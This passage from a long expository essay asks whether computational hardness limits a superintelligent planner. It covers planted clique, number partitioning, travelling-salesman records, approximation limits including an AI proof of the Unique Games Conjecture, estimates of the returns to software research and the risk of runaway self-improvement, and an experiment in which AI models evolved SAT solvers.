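The exhaustive search is infeasible, since a million accounts contain about 10^165 groups of 34. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Open Problem 2.3 (The planted clique problem)* asks whether any polynomial-time algorithm can find groups much smaller than √n, and notes that several cryptographic protocols rely on the assumption that none can. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) improves the methods for groups of size proportional to √n but does not extend them to groups of a smaller order.

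The assumption applies only to a planner that has nothing but the links to work with. Ordinary intelligence gathering, such as reading messages, might be enough to expose a hundred conspirators. Real conspirators also don't choose each other at random, and they leave other traces.

Hiding a solution well is harder than it looks, which helps the planner. Suppose someone picks a secret assignment, generates random three-term clauses, and keeps only those the assignment satisfies. This leaves seven of the eight possible sign patterns, and each variable has its correct sign in four of the seven. With 100 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 300 times, and choosing its more common sign gives the right value more than 99 per cent of the time. A rival who wants to pose a hard problem with a known answer, as is possible in Minicrypt, needs a better design.

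### Splitting a hundred numbers

Number partitioning means dividing n numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. A set of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 can be split in 2^99 ways, and the differences between the two sums are spread over a range of order √n, so the smallest difference is tiny. In *A physicist's approach to number partitioning*, Stephan Mertens gives its typical size as order √n × 2^−n, which is about 8 × 10^−30 for n = 100.

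Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp devised the best fast method. It repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which means putting them in opposite groups. Starting from 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, it gets 6, 5, 4 and 1, then 4, 1 and 1, then 3 and 1, and finally a difference of 2. The best split is 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4, with a difference of 0.

According to *Fast optimization algorithms and the cosmological constant* (2017), when n is large, the method almost always finds a perfect split of n random whole numbers smaller than about n^(0.721 ln n). For n = 100, that limit is 4.4 million. Scaled to numbers between 0 and 1, this means a remaining difference of about 2 × 10^−7, roughly 3 × 10^22 times the smallest possible. The formula is only a rough guide at this size, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

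But if a courier uses the fast method to split 100 parcels of up to 30 kilograms between two vans, the loads differ by about 7 milligrams, which is too little to care about. Mertens calls number partitioning *The Easiest Hard Problem*, and in practice it becomes hard only when the numbers have far more digits than anybody can measure. The relative gap between the best solution and the one a fast method finds can therefore be astronomical but have no practical importance.

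The cosmological paper is a more surprising example. Some physicists had argued that finding a universe with a realistic cosmological constant in certain models of string theory is a partitioning problem so large that solving it by brute force would exceed the computing capacity of the observable universe. In the paper, Ning Bao and colleagues used methods based on Karmarkar and Karp's to find a value of about 10^−120 in a model with a billion dimensions. Because they had so many numbers to combine, they could reach the target without finding a near-optimal solution.

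If somebody did need the very best split, extra effort would help little. *Algorithmic Obstructions in the Random Number Partitioning Problem* (2021) uses the overlap gap to show that stable algorithms fall short of the best split. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem* (2025) shows that polynomials of degree D can't get the difference much below 2^−D. Trying every arrangement of D of the numbers achieves roughly 2^−D. If the pattern holds for all algorithms, each extra binary digit of precision roughly doubles the work, and ingenuity can't change that rate much.

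Exact methods are still useful at moderate sizes. A method known since 1974 solves the problem in about 2^(n/2) steps by listing the possible sums of each half of the numbers and matching them up. For n = 100, that takes about 13 days at a billion steps per second. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an AI result from October that solves subset sum, a more general problem, in O(2^(0.49n)) time. If constant factors didn't matter, this would cut the 13 days to six and a half. With 200 numbers, either method would take at least tens of thousands of years.

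### Methods that crossed a predicted barrier

The theorems about overlap gaps and low-degree polynomials don't rely on unproven assumptions, but each applies only to a specific class of algorithms. None rules out every polynomial-time algorithm. Doing so would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, some polynomial-time algorithm would find the solutions and the hidden groups.

Algebra provides the clearest exception. In random 3-XORSAT, each equation requires the sum of three variables to be odd or even. The solutions split into distant clusters at about 0.818 equations per variable and disappear at about 0.918. Local search gets stuck in between, as the theory predicts. But for n variables, Gaussian elimination finds a solution in about n³ steps at any density where one exists. Results about stable algorithms don't cover elimination, because changing one equation can change its answer everywhere.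 *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) notes that results about low-degree polynomials don't cover it in general either.

This success depends on the equations being correct. If each equation has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a program that needs 1,000 correct ones would pick a correct set about once in 10^46 attempts. Some cryptographers base ciphers on this noisy version of the problem.

Lattice methods are another exception. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, finds fairly short steps between its points in polynomial time. In 2022 Ilias Zadik, Min Jae Song, Alexander Wein and Joan Bruna used it to sort data in d dimensions into two hidden groups with only d + 1 data points, the fewest that contain enough information. Theorists had already proved that low-degree polynomials,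 and another powerful class of methods based on sums of squares, fail with so few, and the problem had looked like another one where nobody could extract the information. This method too needs almost perfectly clean data.

Many theorists responded by restricting their predictions to problems with noise. But in 2025 Rares-Darius Buhai, Jun-Ting Hsieh, Aayush Jain and Pravesh Kothari disproved a general conjecture of this kind. They constructed a noisy problem that low-degree polynomials can't solve but that a method from coding theory can solve in slightly more than polynomial time. Because they designed the problem as a counterexample, the conjecture may still be a good guide to problems that arise naturally.

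A problem with an overlap gap can also be easy without having any hidden algebra. Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm showed this in 2024 for the shortest path between two points in a random network. Two nearly shortest paths share almost all their links or hardly any, yet navigation programs find the shortest path quickly. Frozen solutions don't always make a problem hard either. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) discusses a simple neural network whose typical solutions are isolated from one another. Efficient algorithms can still train such networks because they find rare solutions in unusual regions.

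The exceptions support Gwern's view that a better method can remove an apparent limit, and a superhuman mathematician should excel at such discoveries. But each exception relied on a special feature of the problem, such as linear equations or exact numbers. Researchers have studied planted clique seriously since the 1990s without finding such a feature.

Even that kind of cleverness may not help with number partitioning. In 2025 Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan showed that if certain lattice problems are very hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better than Karmarkar and Karp's on random inputs. This result is stronger than one that covers only stable algorithms, but it depends on an assumption that could be false.

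### What AI had settled by late 2026

AI systems solved many open problems in complexity theory that autumn, but none of the October results in Fortnow's selection are about planted clique or finding solutions to random k-SAT. One group of papers in the selection is about the densities at which random formulas stop having solutions. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026), also from October, still describes the limit for general polynomial-time search as open.

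The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis affects average-case theory less than worst-case theory. As Szeider notes, every lower bound that relied on the hypothesis has lost its premise. Bresler and Huang's theorem and the other overlap-gap results never relied on it, so they still hold.

The AI result that bears most directly on typical inputs concerns quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that in November an AI proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about an enormous list of random bits, and we count only how many bits it reads. The theorem implies that a quantum computer has at most a polynomial advantage over an ordinary one on most such lists. Quantum computers can still have a huge advantage on problems with the right structure, such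 as factoring. But a planner facing purely random data couldn't count on quantum hardware for an exponential reduction in the number of bits it has to read, and Aaronson adds that most experts never expected one.

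## How near to optimal good heuristics come

Few planners need the best possible solution. A courier whose routes are 0.05 per cent longer than necessary would gain almost nothing from perfect ones. For some NP-hard problems, heuristics already come that close to optimal on instances with more than a million parts. This is good evidence that NP-hardness need not prevent a planner from finding near-optimal solutions, but it also means a smarter planner could improve very little on these problems.

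### The longest tours

William Cook's group at the University of Waterloo has tracked progress on the travelling salesman problem for decades, and the largest instance it lists with a proven shortest tour has 85,900 points. The instance arose in chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, and the program Concorde solved it in 2005–06 (University of Waterloo, *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*). Because a programming error could easily spoil such a long computation, *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) supplied software and data for checking the result.

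In 2025 the group solved its largest instance on real roads, a walking tour of 81,998 bars. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the length as 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds. No other order would save even a second of the estimated walking time, although the number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits. According to the same page, newspapers regularly call far smaller instances impossible. The *Washington Post*, for example, once wrote that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the shortest tour of 22 cities, which is true only of a program that checks every tour. University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer found the shortest tour of 383 Korean mountains in 0.88 seconds.

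Finding the bar tour was much easier than proving that it was the shortest. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour had found a tour 0.09 per cent longer than the optimal one. By the next day he had merged 47 tours into one that was later proved optimal. The proof took until March and used about 44 years of processor time. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares this proof with earlier ones.

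| Tour | Year solved | Stops | Subproblems examined | Processor time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 2016 | 49,603 | 830,505 | 231 |
| UK pubs | 2018 | 49,687 | 557,271 | 250 |
| Dutch monuments | 2021 | 57,912 | 386,025 | 97 |
| Japanese shops | 2024 | 40,426 | 113,651 | 43 |
| Korean bars | 2025 | 81,998 | 2,121 | 44 |

The Korean proof needed so few subproblems because Cook's group spent far longer on each, testing 16 ways to split a subproblem before choosing one. The group can't rule out luck, since repeating such a computation many times would take too much computing time.

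Nobody has solved the World Tour, a travelling salesman problem with 1,904,711 towns, villages and research bases. Every tour is at least 7,512,218 kilometres long, a lower bound that has not changed since 2007. The table compares that bound with the record tours on the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page and one from an older version of the page.

| Date | Best tour (km) | Excess over the 2007 bound |
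|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 7,518,426 | 0.083% |
| December 2003 | 7,516,354 | 0.055% |
| November 2008 | 7,515,948 | 0.050% |
| October 2011 | 7,515,778 | 0.0474% |
| February 2021 | 7,515,756 | 0.0471% |
| October 2025 | 44 metres shorter | 0.0471% |

The tour has become only 0.008 per cent shorter since December 2003, when the University of Waterloo could prove only that the record was within 0.076 per cent of the shortest possible. Most of the fall in the gap since then therefore came from a better bound, which showed that the old tour was closer to optimal than anyone could then prove. The remaining possible improvement is probably smaller than 0.047 per cent, because Helsgaun's tours of the Japanese shops and Korean bars both turned out to be optimal.

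The number of stops on a tour is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a remaining gap of about 0.03 per cent for a tour of 33,708 places in Burma, which has fewer than half as many stops as the tour of Korean bars.

### How a program shortens a tour

Helsgaun's program extends a method that Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan of Bell Labs published in 1973. The simplest way to improve a tour is to remove two links and reconnect the pieces the other way. In the earlier four-city example, the tour A-C-B-D-A had length 59. Replacing AC and BD (total length 33) with AB and CD (total length 19) gives the shortest tour, of length 45. On a flat map, such swaps can remove every crossing, because two links that cross are always longer in total than the two that replace them.

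Sometimes no single swap shortens the tour, but changing several links at once would. Lin and Kernighan's method builds these larger changes step by step. Suppose it removes a link of 10 km and adds one of 6 km, and then has to remove another of 7 km. Closing the tour now would take a link of 12 km and make the tour 1 km longer, so a program that made only simple swaps would reject the change. Lin–Kernighan instead adds a link of 8 km, removes one of 9 km and closes the tour with one of 5 km, which makes the tour 7 km shorter than it was at the start. The method continues the chain only while the links removed are longer in total than those added, which keeps the search short.

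Helsgaun's version can exchange five links in a single step and considers only a few promising neighbours for each city. Yuichi Nagata found the latest World Tour record by adding the previous record to a large collection of good tours and repeatedly combining pairs of them.

### How a lower bound certifies a tour

To tell how close a tour is to the shortest possible, a program needs a length that no tour can beat. Every tour uses two links at each city, so at best it uses the two shortest there. In the four-city example, the two shortest links add up to 24 at A, 22 at B, 21 at C and 23 at D, for a total of 90. Adding up a tour's links city by city counts each link twice, once at each end, so no tour can be shorter than half of 90, which is 45. The tour of length 45 is therefore the best, and proving this didn't require checking the other two tours.

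On larger maps this simple bound is usually too low. With three cities on each side of a mountain range, for instance, the shortest links may form two separate loops instead of one tour. The program therefore adds a rule that at least two links must connect any group of cities to the rest. It also allows fractional links, which makes the problem a linear program. In Cook's description, the program may "send half a salesman along both branches of the fork". Every real tour obeys the rules, so none can be shorter than the linear program's best answer.

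These two kinds of rule give the Held–Karp bound. In *Estimating the Held-Karp lower bound for the geometric TSP*, Valenzuela and Jones recommend using the bound to judge tours on large problems when the shortest tour is unknown. For randomly placed cities, the bound is usually less than 1 per cent below the length of the shortest tour. Concorde adds more rules to raise the bound, then splits the problem when they stop helping, much as the MILP solver did for the workshop.

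### People drawing tours

MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, tested how well people find short tours unaided on maps with 10 or 20 points. They suspected that a map's difficulty depends on how many points lie inside the boundary, the loop formed by a rubber band stretched around all the points. Their results supported this. The shortest tour always visits the boundary points in order, so if 7 of 10 points are on the boundary, only 504 of the 181,440 possible tours could be the shortest.

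Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) tested people on problems with up to 120 points in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* and found that the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. In these experiments, people's tours were about 1 per cent longer than the shortest possible for 10 to 20 points and about 11 per cent longer for 120. A perfect program could therefore shorten the human tours by about 10 per cent at 120 points, but by only about 1 per cent at 10 to 20.

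People solve travelling salesperson problems well partly because they can see the whole map. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Spatial and contextual factors in human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, found that people's tours of small maps compared well with those of several computer algorithms, and attributed this to human perception. People also beat the rule of always going to the nearest unvisited point, and they rarely draw tours that cross themselves, as MacGregor notes in a later article. A dispatcher with forty vans, one-way streets and customers who are home only after six can't see a good plan at a glance, so these experiments probably understate how much a program could improve on unaided people in such work.

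### What a few per cent is worth

The best-known savings from routing software are those reported by the delivery company UPS. It said its system ORION, fully installed in the United States in 2016, saves about 100 million miles and 300 to 400 million dollars a year. Over 55,000 routes, that is about seven miles per route each working day. The dollar savings were less than 1 per cent of the company's costs, but 4 to 5 per cent of its 2015 operating profit of 7.7 billion dollars. UPS had spent heavily on ORION and had reason to report a success. These savings are also relative to drivers' old routes, so they don't show how much more a better program could save.

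Boston's school bus routes had more room for improvement. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin of MIT reported that their software let the city run 50 fewer buses out of about 650 and save $5 million a year. It computed several sets of routes for each school, then chose the combination that let buses serve one school after another. Optimizing each school's routes separately would have missed this gain, which came from planning the schools together. The researchers also used their method to propose new school start times, but the city dropped that plan after parents protested.

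Amazon offered prizes for software that could predict the routes its experienced drivers would choose, which are often not the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *Traveling Salesman Problem* page, a team that included Cook and Helsgaun won the first prize of 100,000 dollars. The team combined Helsgaun's heuristic with rules drawn from drivers' past routes. Drivers' knowledge of parking and gates was more useful to Amazon than shortening routes by the last fraction of a per cent.

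Very small gaps can also be meaningless when the data contain larger errors. The Korean walking times are estimates, so a tour calculated to be 0.09 per cent longer, a difference of less than four hours in 178 days, might well be quicker to walk. The gap for the courier's parcels was also too small to matter, at 7 milligrams, although it was huge in relative terms.

A small gap in one measure can be a large gap in another. Suppose astronomers submit 1,000 requests to use a telescope, and so many clash that the observatory can grant only 10. A program that refuses 995 requests is within about 0.5 per cent of the fewest possible refusals, but it grants 5 requests when it could grant 10. Knowing that a heuristic comes "within 1 per cent" of optimal is therefore informative only if the planner cares about the quantity being measured. In SAT, satisfying almost all the constraints may be worth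 nothing, since a chip that breaks one rule in a thousand still doesn't work.

### Guarantees and typical results

The methods that do best on real maps often have no useful guarantee. In the 1990s David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch tested several of them on cities placed at random in a square and compared the tour lengths with the Held–Karp bound.

| Method | Typical excess over the bound | Largest possible excess over the shortest tour |
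|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest unvisited city | 25% | No fixed limit |
| Christofides's method (1976) | 10% | 50% |
| Swapping two links at a time | 5% | No fixed limit |
| Lin–Kernighan | 2% | No fixed limit |

The guarantee assumes that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct link. With only this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a little under 1 per cent of the shortest tour unless P = NP. This limit does not apply to points on a flat map, for which Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest, however small.

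For some problems, theorists know exactly how good a guarantee can be. In a 3-SAT formula, each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a random assignment satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. A simple program can always match that average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee even 88 per cent unless P = NP.

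According to *Optimal Inapproximability with Universal Factor Graphs*, by Austrin, Brown-Cohen and Håstad, this limit remains even if the planner knows in advance which variables appear together in each clause and can prepare. A hospital could therefore still face the worst case even if its roster always links the same people and only their preferences change. Yet SAT solvers routinely satisfy every clause of industrial formulas with millions of variables.

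Max-Cut is the task of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found the best-known guarantee in 1995. Their method represents each member of the network by an arrow, points the arrows of linked members as far apart as it can, and then forms the two groups by cutting the space of arrows in half at random. For three members that are all linked, the arrows are 120 degrees apart, and a random cut separates each pair with probability 2/3. The expected number of links between the groups is therefore 2, the most possible.

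The arrows also give an upper bound on the best possible cut. A pair at angle θ contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the bound, which comes to 2.25 for the three members. A random cut separates the pair with probability θ/180. The ratio of that probability to the pair's contribution is never below 0.878, a minimum it reaches at about 134 degrees. On any network, the method's average cut is therefore at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible. In Goemans and Williamson's tests on random networks, it usually came within 4 per cent of the best.

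### The Unique Games theorem

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would explain why nobody could improve on this guarantee and many others. Suppose a carrier visits each town once a week and has rules such as "Bath's delivery is two days after Ayr's". Once it picks a day for Ayr, the rules determine the day for every town connected to Ayr. If all the rules are compatible, a program can quickly find a timetable by trying each day of the week for Ayr. But if some rules are wrong, following them spreads the errors, and this fast method no longer works (Lipton 2010, *unique games a three act play*).

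Khot's conjecture concerns rules of this kind with more than seven possible values. If it is true, then with enough values it is NP-hard, for example, to distinguish a set of rules of which 99 per cent can hold together from one of which at most 1 per cent can. Theorists then proved that beating the best-known guarantees for many other problems, including Max-Cut, would be at least as hard. After Khot won a major prize in 2014, Aaronson wrote in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that there was no firm consensus about whether the conjecture was true.

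OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture in 2026. Rumours of the proof spread in September, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists rushing to publish their own result before OpenAI released the proof on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She called the new construction "alien craziness" and noted that the model had proved the conjecture's main consequences without using the conjecture itself.

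One of those direct proofs concerns scheduling the telescope while refusing as few requests as possible, a problem theorists call Vertex Cover. A simple method repeatedly picks two requests that clash and refuses both. Any valid schedule must refuse at least one from each pair, so this method never refuses more than twice as many requests as necessary. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, lists the proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better fixed factor than this simple method does.

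These limits apply to any planner that runs on an ordinary computer, however intelligent, because the theorems cover algorithms that nobody has invented yet. If P ≠ NP and the unique games conjecture is true, a superintelligence can't beat the 1995 guarantee for Max-Cut in polynomial time. It could take longer, however. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that takes more than polynomial time but much less than exhaustive search.

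Like NP-hardness, these limits concern only the worst case, so a planner could find better solutions for every network anyone has ever drawn without improving the guarantee. It can also compute an upper bound for each network to see the most its solution could still improve. Adams's claim that hardness applies to every mind is correct for guarantees, but Gwern is right that an agent can often do without them.

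The near-optimal tours support Gwern's view of hardness, but they also limit what a more intelligent agent could gain by planning better routes. If driving is again a fifth of a courier's costs and its routes are 0.05 per cent too long, perfect routes would save only 0.01 per cent of its costs. A courier whose hand-planned routes are 11 per cent too long could save about 2 per cent, but existing software could achieve nearly all of that saving.

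## What more research, by people and by AI, adds to algorithms

Existing software already finds nearly perfect delivery routes, but many other algorithms could still improve a lot. AI systems now do some of the research. How much more research adds depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If doubling the research eventually more than doubles the efficiency of software, an AI that improves its own software could progress faster and faster. If the gain is smaller, progress slows but needn't stop.

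### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. He applied it to the productivity of whole economies, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Let A be the efficiency of a program, which doubles when the program needs half as much computation for the same result. Let I be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Then:

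growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the program gets better. If β is 1, a team that has doubled its program's efficiency then improves it at half the previous percentage rate.

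The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If research input, I, grows by 10 per cent a year, the growth rate of efficiency, A, can stay constant only if I^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Efficiency must then grow by r times 10 per cent a year. In the long run, 1 per cent more research input therefore raises efficiency by r per cent.

### Why r = 1 matters when AI does the research

The value r = 1 has no special significance while people do the research, but it becomes a threshold if better software also means more researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a post about the same work, supposes that AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers do all the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so research input is proportional to A and the growth rate of A is proportional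 to A^(λ − β). As the software improves, this growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| r | Years taken by successive doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Linear, without limit |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | Infinite after about 3.4 years |

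No real program can become infinitely efficient, so in the last row, growth would accelerate until something outside the equation stopped it. The first row also has no ceiling, and it matches the version of Naam's model in which work accumulates.

The threshold for r is lower if AI also produces the money for more computers. In an example by Erdil and colleagues, runaway growth occurs if r plus the exponent on capital in the economy is above 1. If that exponent is 0.4, r only has to exceed 0.6. An estimate of r between 0.6 and 1 would therefore be evidence against runaway growth from software alone, but not from software and hardware together.

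### The estimate from computer chess

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much their improvements increase its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted those measurements into computation saved, which gave them 255 data points between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on Fishtest, a network of computers that compares proposed changes with the existing version.

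Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. The ratio of these rates, 2.4, is a misleading estimate of r, because the same calculation would give an infinite return for a team of constant size that still made some progress. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data don't rule out a value above 1.

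If an AI's own software followed the fitted exponents, 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the one before. A thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, would take about 13 times as long as the first doubling. Growth just below the threshold looks almost exponential for a long time, so a forecaster might not be able to tell it from growth just above the threshold.

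The low value of the exponent λ matters more for an AI company that plans to run many copies of its best researcher, because a thousand times as much research effort makes progress only about 15 times faster.

### One data point each for SAT and linear programming

Records for other kinds of software are less detailed than Stockfish's. Erdil and colleagues started with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it using a single average rate of progress for each field. They measured research input by counting the authors who published on the subject.

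| Field | Median r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Epoch AI's post describes all four medians as above 1, but not significantly. That is wrong for SAT, because the whole interval in the paper lies above 1. Taken literally, the analysis implies a more than 95 per cent probability that returns to research on SAT solvers are high enough for a runaway.

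The rate of progress for SAT shouldn't be taken literally, because it wasn't measured. Erdil and colleagues assumed that SAT software doubled in speed every two years from 1997 to 2018. They based this on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement in the abstract of the time-leap paper that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But the time-leap experiment counted solved instances and didn't measure a speedup.

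The estimate of r for SAT depends considerably on the rate of progress used. Simply dividing the growth rates gives an r of 4.2, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 8 per cent a year. Grace found that solving times fell by 19 per cent a year between 2007 and 2011, which means that speed doubled every 3.3 years. With the same growth in authors, that rate gives an r of about 2.5.

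The linear programming estimate has a better source, the ninefold software speedup that Koch and colleagues measured over about twenty years. But linear programs aren't NP-hard. If research on integer programs had grown as fast as research on linear programs, the same study's 50-fold speedup for integer programs would give a ratio of about 2.7, compared with 1.5 for linear programs. Returns may therefore have been higher for integer programming, the harder problem, perhaps because it had more room for improvement.

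Forecasts already use these estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, sets its default return for software at 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues. That default is above the threshold, while the estimate from the best data is below it. The modellers allow for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in the parameter they derive from the default.

### What extra research would do for a planner

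The return r measures efficiency, but the size of the problems a planner can solve also matters, so even an r above 1 may not overcome every obstacle. The next table shows the eventual effect of a thousandfold increase in research at three of the estimated values of r.

| | r = 0.83 | r = 1.08 | r = 3.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual speedup | 300 | 1,700 | 42 billion |
| Extra variables if running time grows as 2^n | 8 | 11 | 35 |
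| Increase in problem size if running time grows as n^3 | 7-fold | 12-fold | 3,500-fold |

The 42 billion figure isn't credible, because it extends a guess about 21 years of progress far beyond any observed speedup. But even a speedup that large would add only 35 variables to the problems we could solve in the same time, if running time doubles with each variable. Adams's argument therefore depends less on the size of r than on whether research also slows the growth of running time as problems get larger.

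The threshold also has a narrower meaning than the table of estimates suggests. Research feeds back into itself only if it improves the researcher, as it would if an AI reduced the computation needed to run its own software. A faster SAT solver doesn't speed up the people who write SAT solvers, except when they happen to use one. SAT and chess are therefore only analogies for an AI that improves itself. The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning aren't an exact match either, as Epoch AI points out, because they measure how much computation or experience a system needs during training, not how much computation it needs to run afterwards.

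### Mismeasured inputs

The number of authors is a poor measure of the work that goes into solvers. Most people who publish on linear programming use it as a tool for other work, while the programmers at the companies that sell the leading solvers may publish very little. The simple ratio for SAT would double to more than 8 if the relevant effort had grown by 4 per cent a year instead of 8, and would fall to about 2 if it had grown by 16 per cent. Effort is especially hard to measure in new fields, because the number of specialists can grow from almost nothing while the number of people in the wider field hardly changes.

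Erdil and colleagues found the same weakness in a famous estimate for the American economy. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom had put r at about 0.32 by comparing productivity with spending on research, adjusted for researchers' wages. Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 from the same data, but they couldn't show that the measured research had any effect on productivity. Research and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of data gave about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent years would.

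For Stockfish, the researchers did find a statistically significant effect of testing on progress. But cause and effect may run both ways, since developers probably run more tests when they have promising ideas. The researchers tried to separate the two directions and couldn't.

### The need for hardware

The model of a software runaway holds the number of computers fixed, but past researchers never worked under that condition. While linear programming software became nine times faster, computers became about 20 times faster, which let researchers try methods that would once have been too slow to test. An estimate that credits researchers with all the software progress therefore exaggerates what they would have achieved with the computers of 2000.

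Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the research input but doubling only one raises it by 41 per cent. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, extra thinking brings half the measured return. The return falls from 1.08 to 0.54 for linear programming, well below the threshold, and from 3.54 to 1.77 for SAT, still above it. Nobody has measured the true split between thinking and experiments.

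Better software may not reduce the computing time that experiments take. For example, Fishtest compares two versions of the chess engine Stockfish by having them play thousands of games with a fixed amount of time per move or per game. A more efficient engine plays better in that time, but the test takes just as long, so Stockfish's developers still need more machines to run more tests. The same is true of SAT if researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with hard ones that use up the full time limit.

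Epoch AI accepts that dependence on hardware could prevent a runaway and doesn't regard the estimates as strong evidence for one. But a researcher who thinks better may need fewer experiments, and Sotala and others expect this of a superintelligence. The equation has no term for this effect, because it counts better research only as more research.

### Seventy rounds of work on a SAT solver

AI systems have also begun to improve solvers directly. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a system called SATLUTION from two Claude models. They gave it the code of five strong solvers from 2024 and the 400 instances from that year's competition.

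In each round, the first model studied the code and the latest results and planned a change. The second model wrote the change, which could affect any of the program's hundreds of files. The system then checked that the new solver compiled and gave correct answers, including valid proofs when a formula had no solution. If the solver passed, the system ran it on the instances, spread over 800 processor nodes. The models also recorded rules about what had worked and what to avoid.

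People supplied the starting code, wrote the first set of rules and designed the tests. The models did consistently worse without those initial rules. The tests were also necessary, because over the whole process 11 versions crashed on some instances, four failed the correctness checks and nine were much slower than their predecessors.

Yu and colleagues then compared the results with those of the two best solvers from the 2025 SAT Competition on that year's instances, which SATLUTION had never used.

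| Solver | Solved in the researchers' test | Official competition result |
|---|---|---|
| Best three SATLUTION solvers | 347, 345 and 344 | Not entered |
| 2025 winner | 334 | 327 |
| 2025 runner-up | 331 | 321 |

The best AI-written solver solved 13 more instances than the competition winner, or about 4 per cent more. This comparison uses the winner's score of 334 on the researchers' machines, so that both solvers ran on the same hardware. The winner had solved seven fewer on the competition's machines, so 70 rounds of AI research added about twice as many instances as changing machines did.

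SATLUTION's lead of 13 instances is respectable compared with human progress. In the SAT Museum's tests on instances from 2022, the number solved rose by about seven a year from the 2008 solvers to the 2021 solvers. By that rough standard, SATLUTION was almost two years ahead of the people who had started from the same public software, although a 2025 instance isn't necessarily as hard as a 2022 one.

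Most of the improvement came early, with rapid progress in the first five to ten rounds as the system combined the strengths of the five original solvers. Later changes were subtler and helped less, and the system took about 50 rounds to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances. Combining existing solvers is an easy source of gains that runs out, much as we would expect if β is large. But we can't estimate r for AI research from this experiment, because the better SAT solvers didn't make the Claude models better at programming.

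Counting solved instances also can't establish whether running time now grows more slowly. That would require a test like the chip-checking study. The evolved solvers started from programs based on clause learning, so the limits of resolution still apply wherever they rely on resolution alone.

### Winning at heuristics

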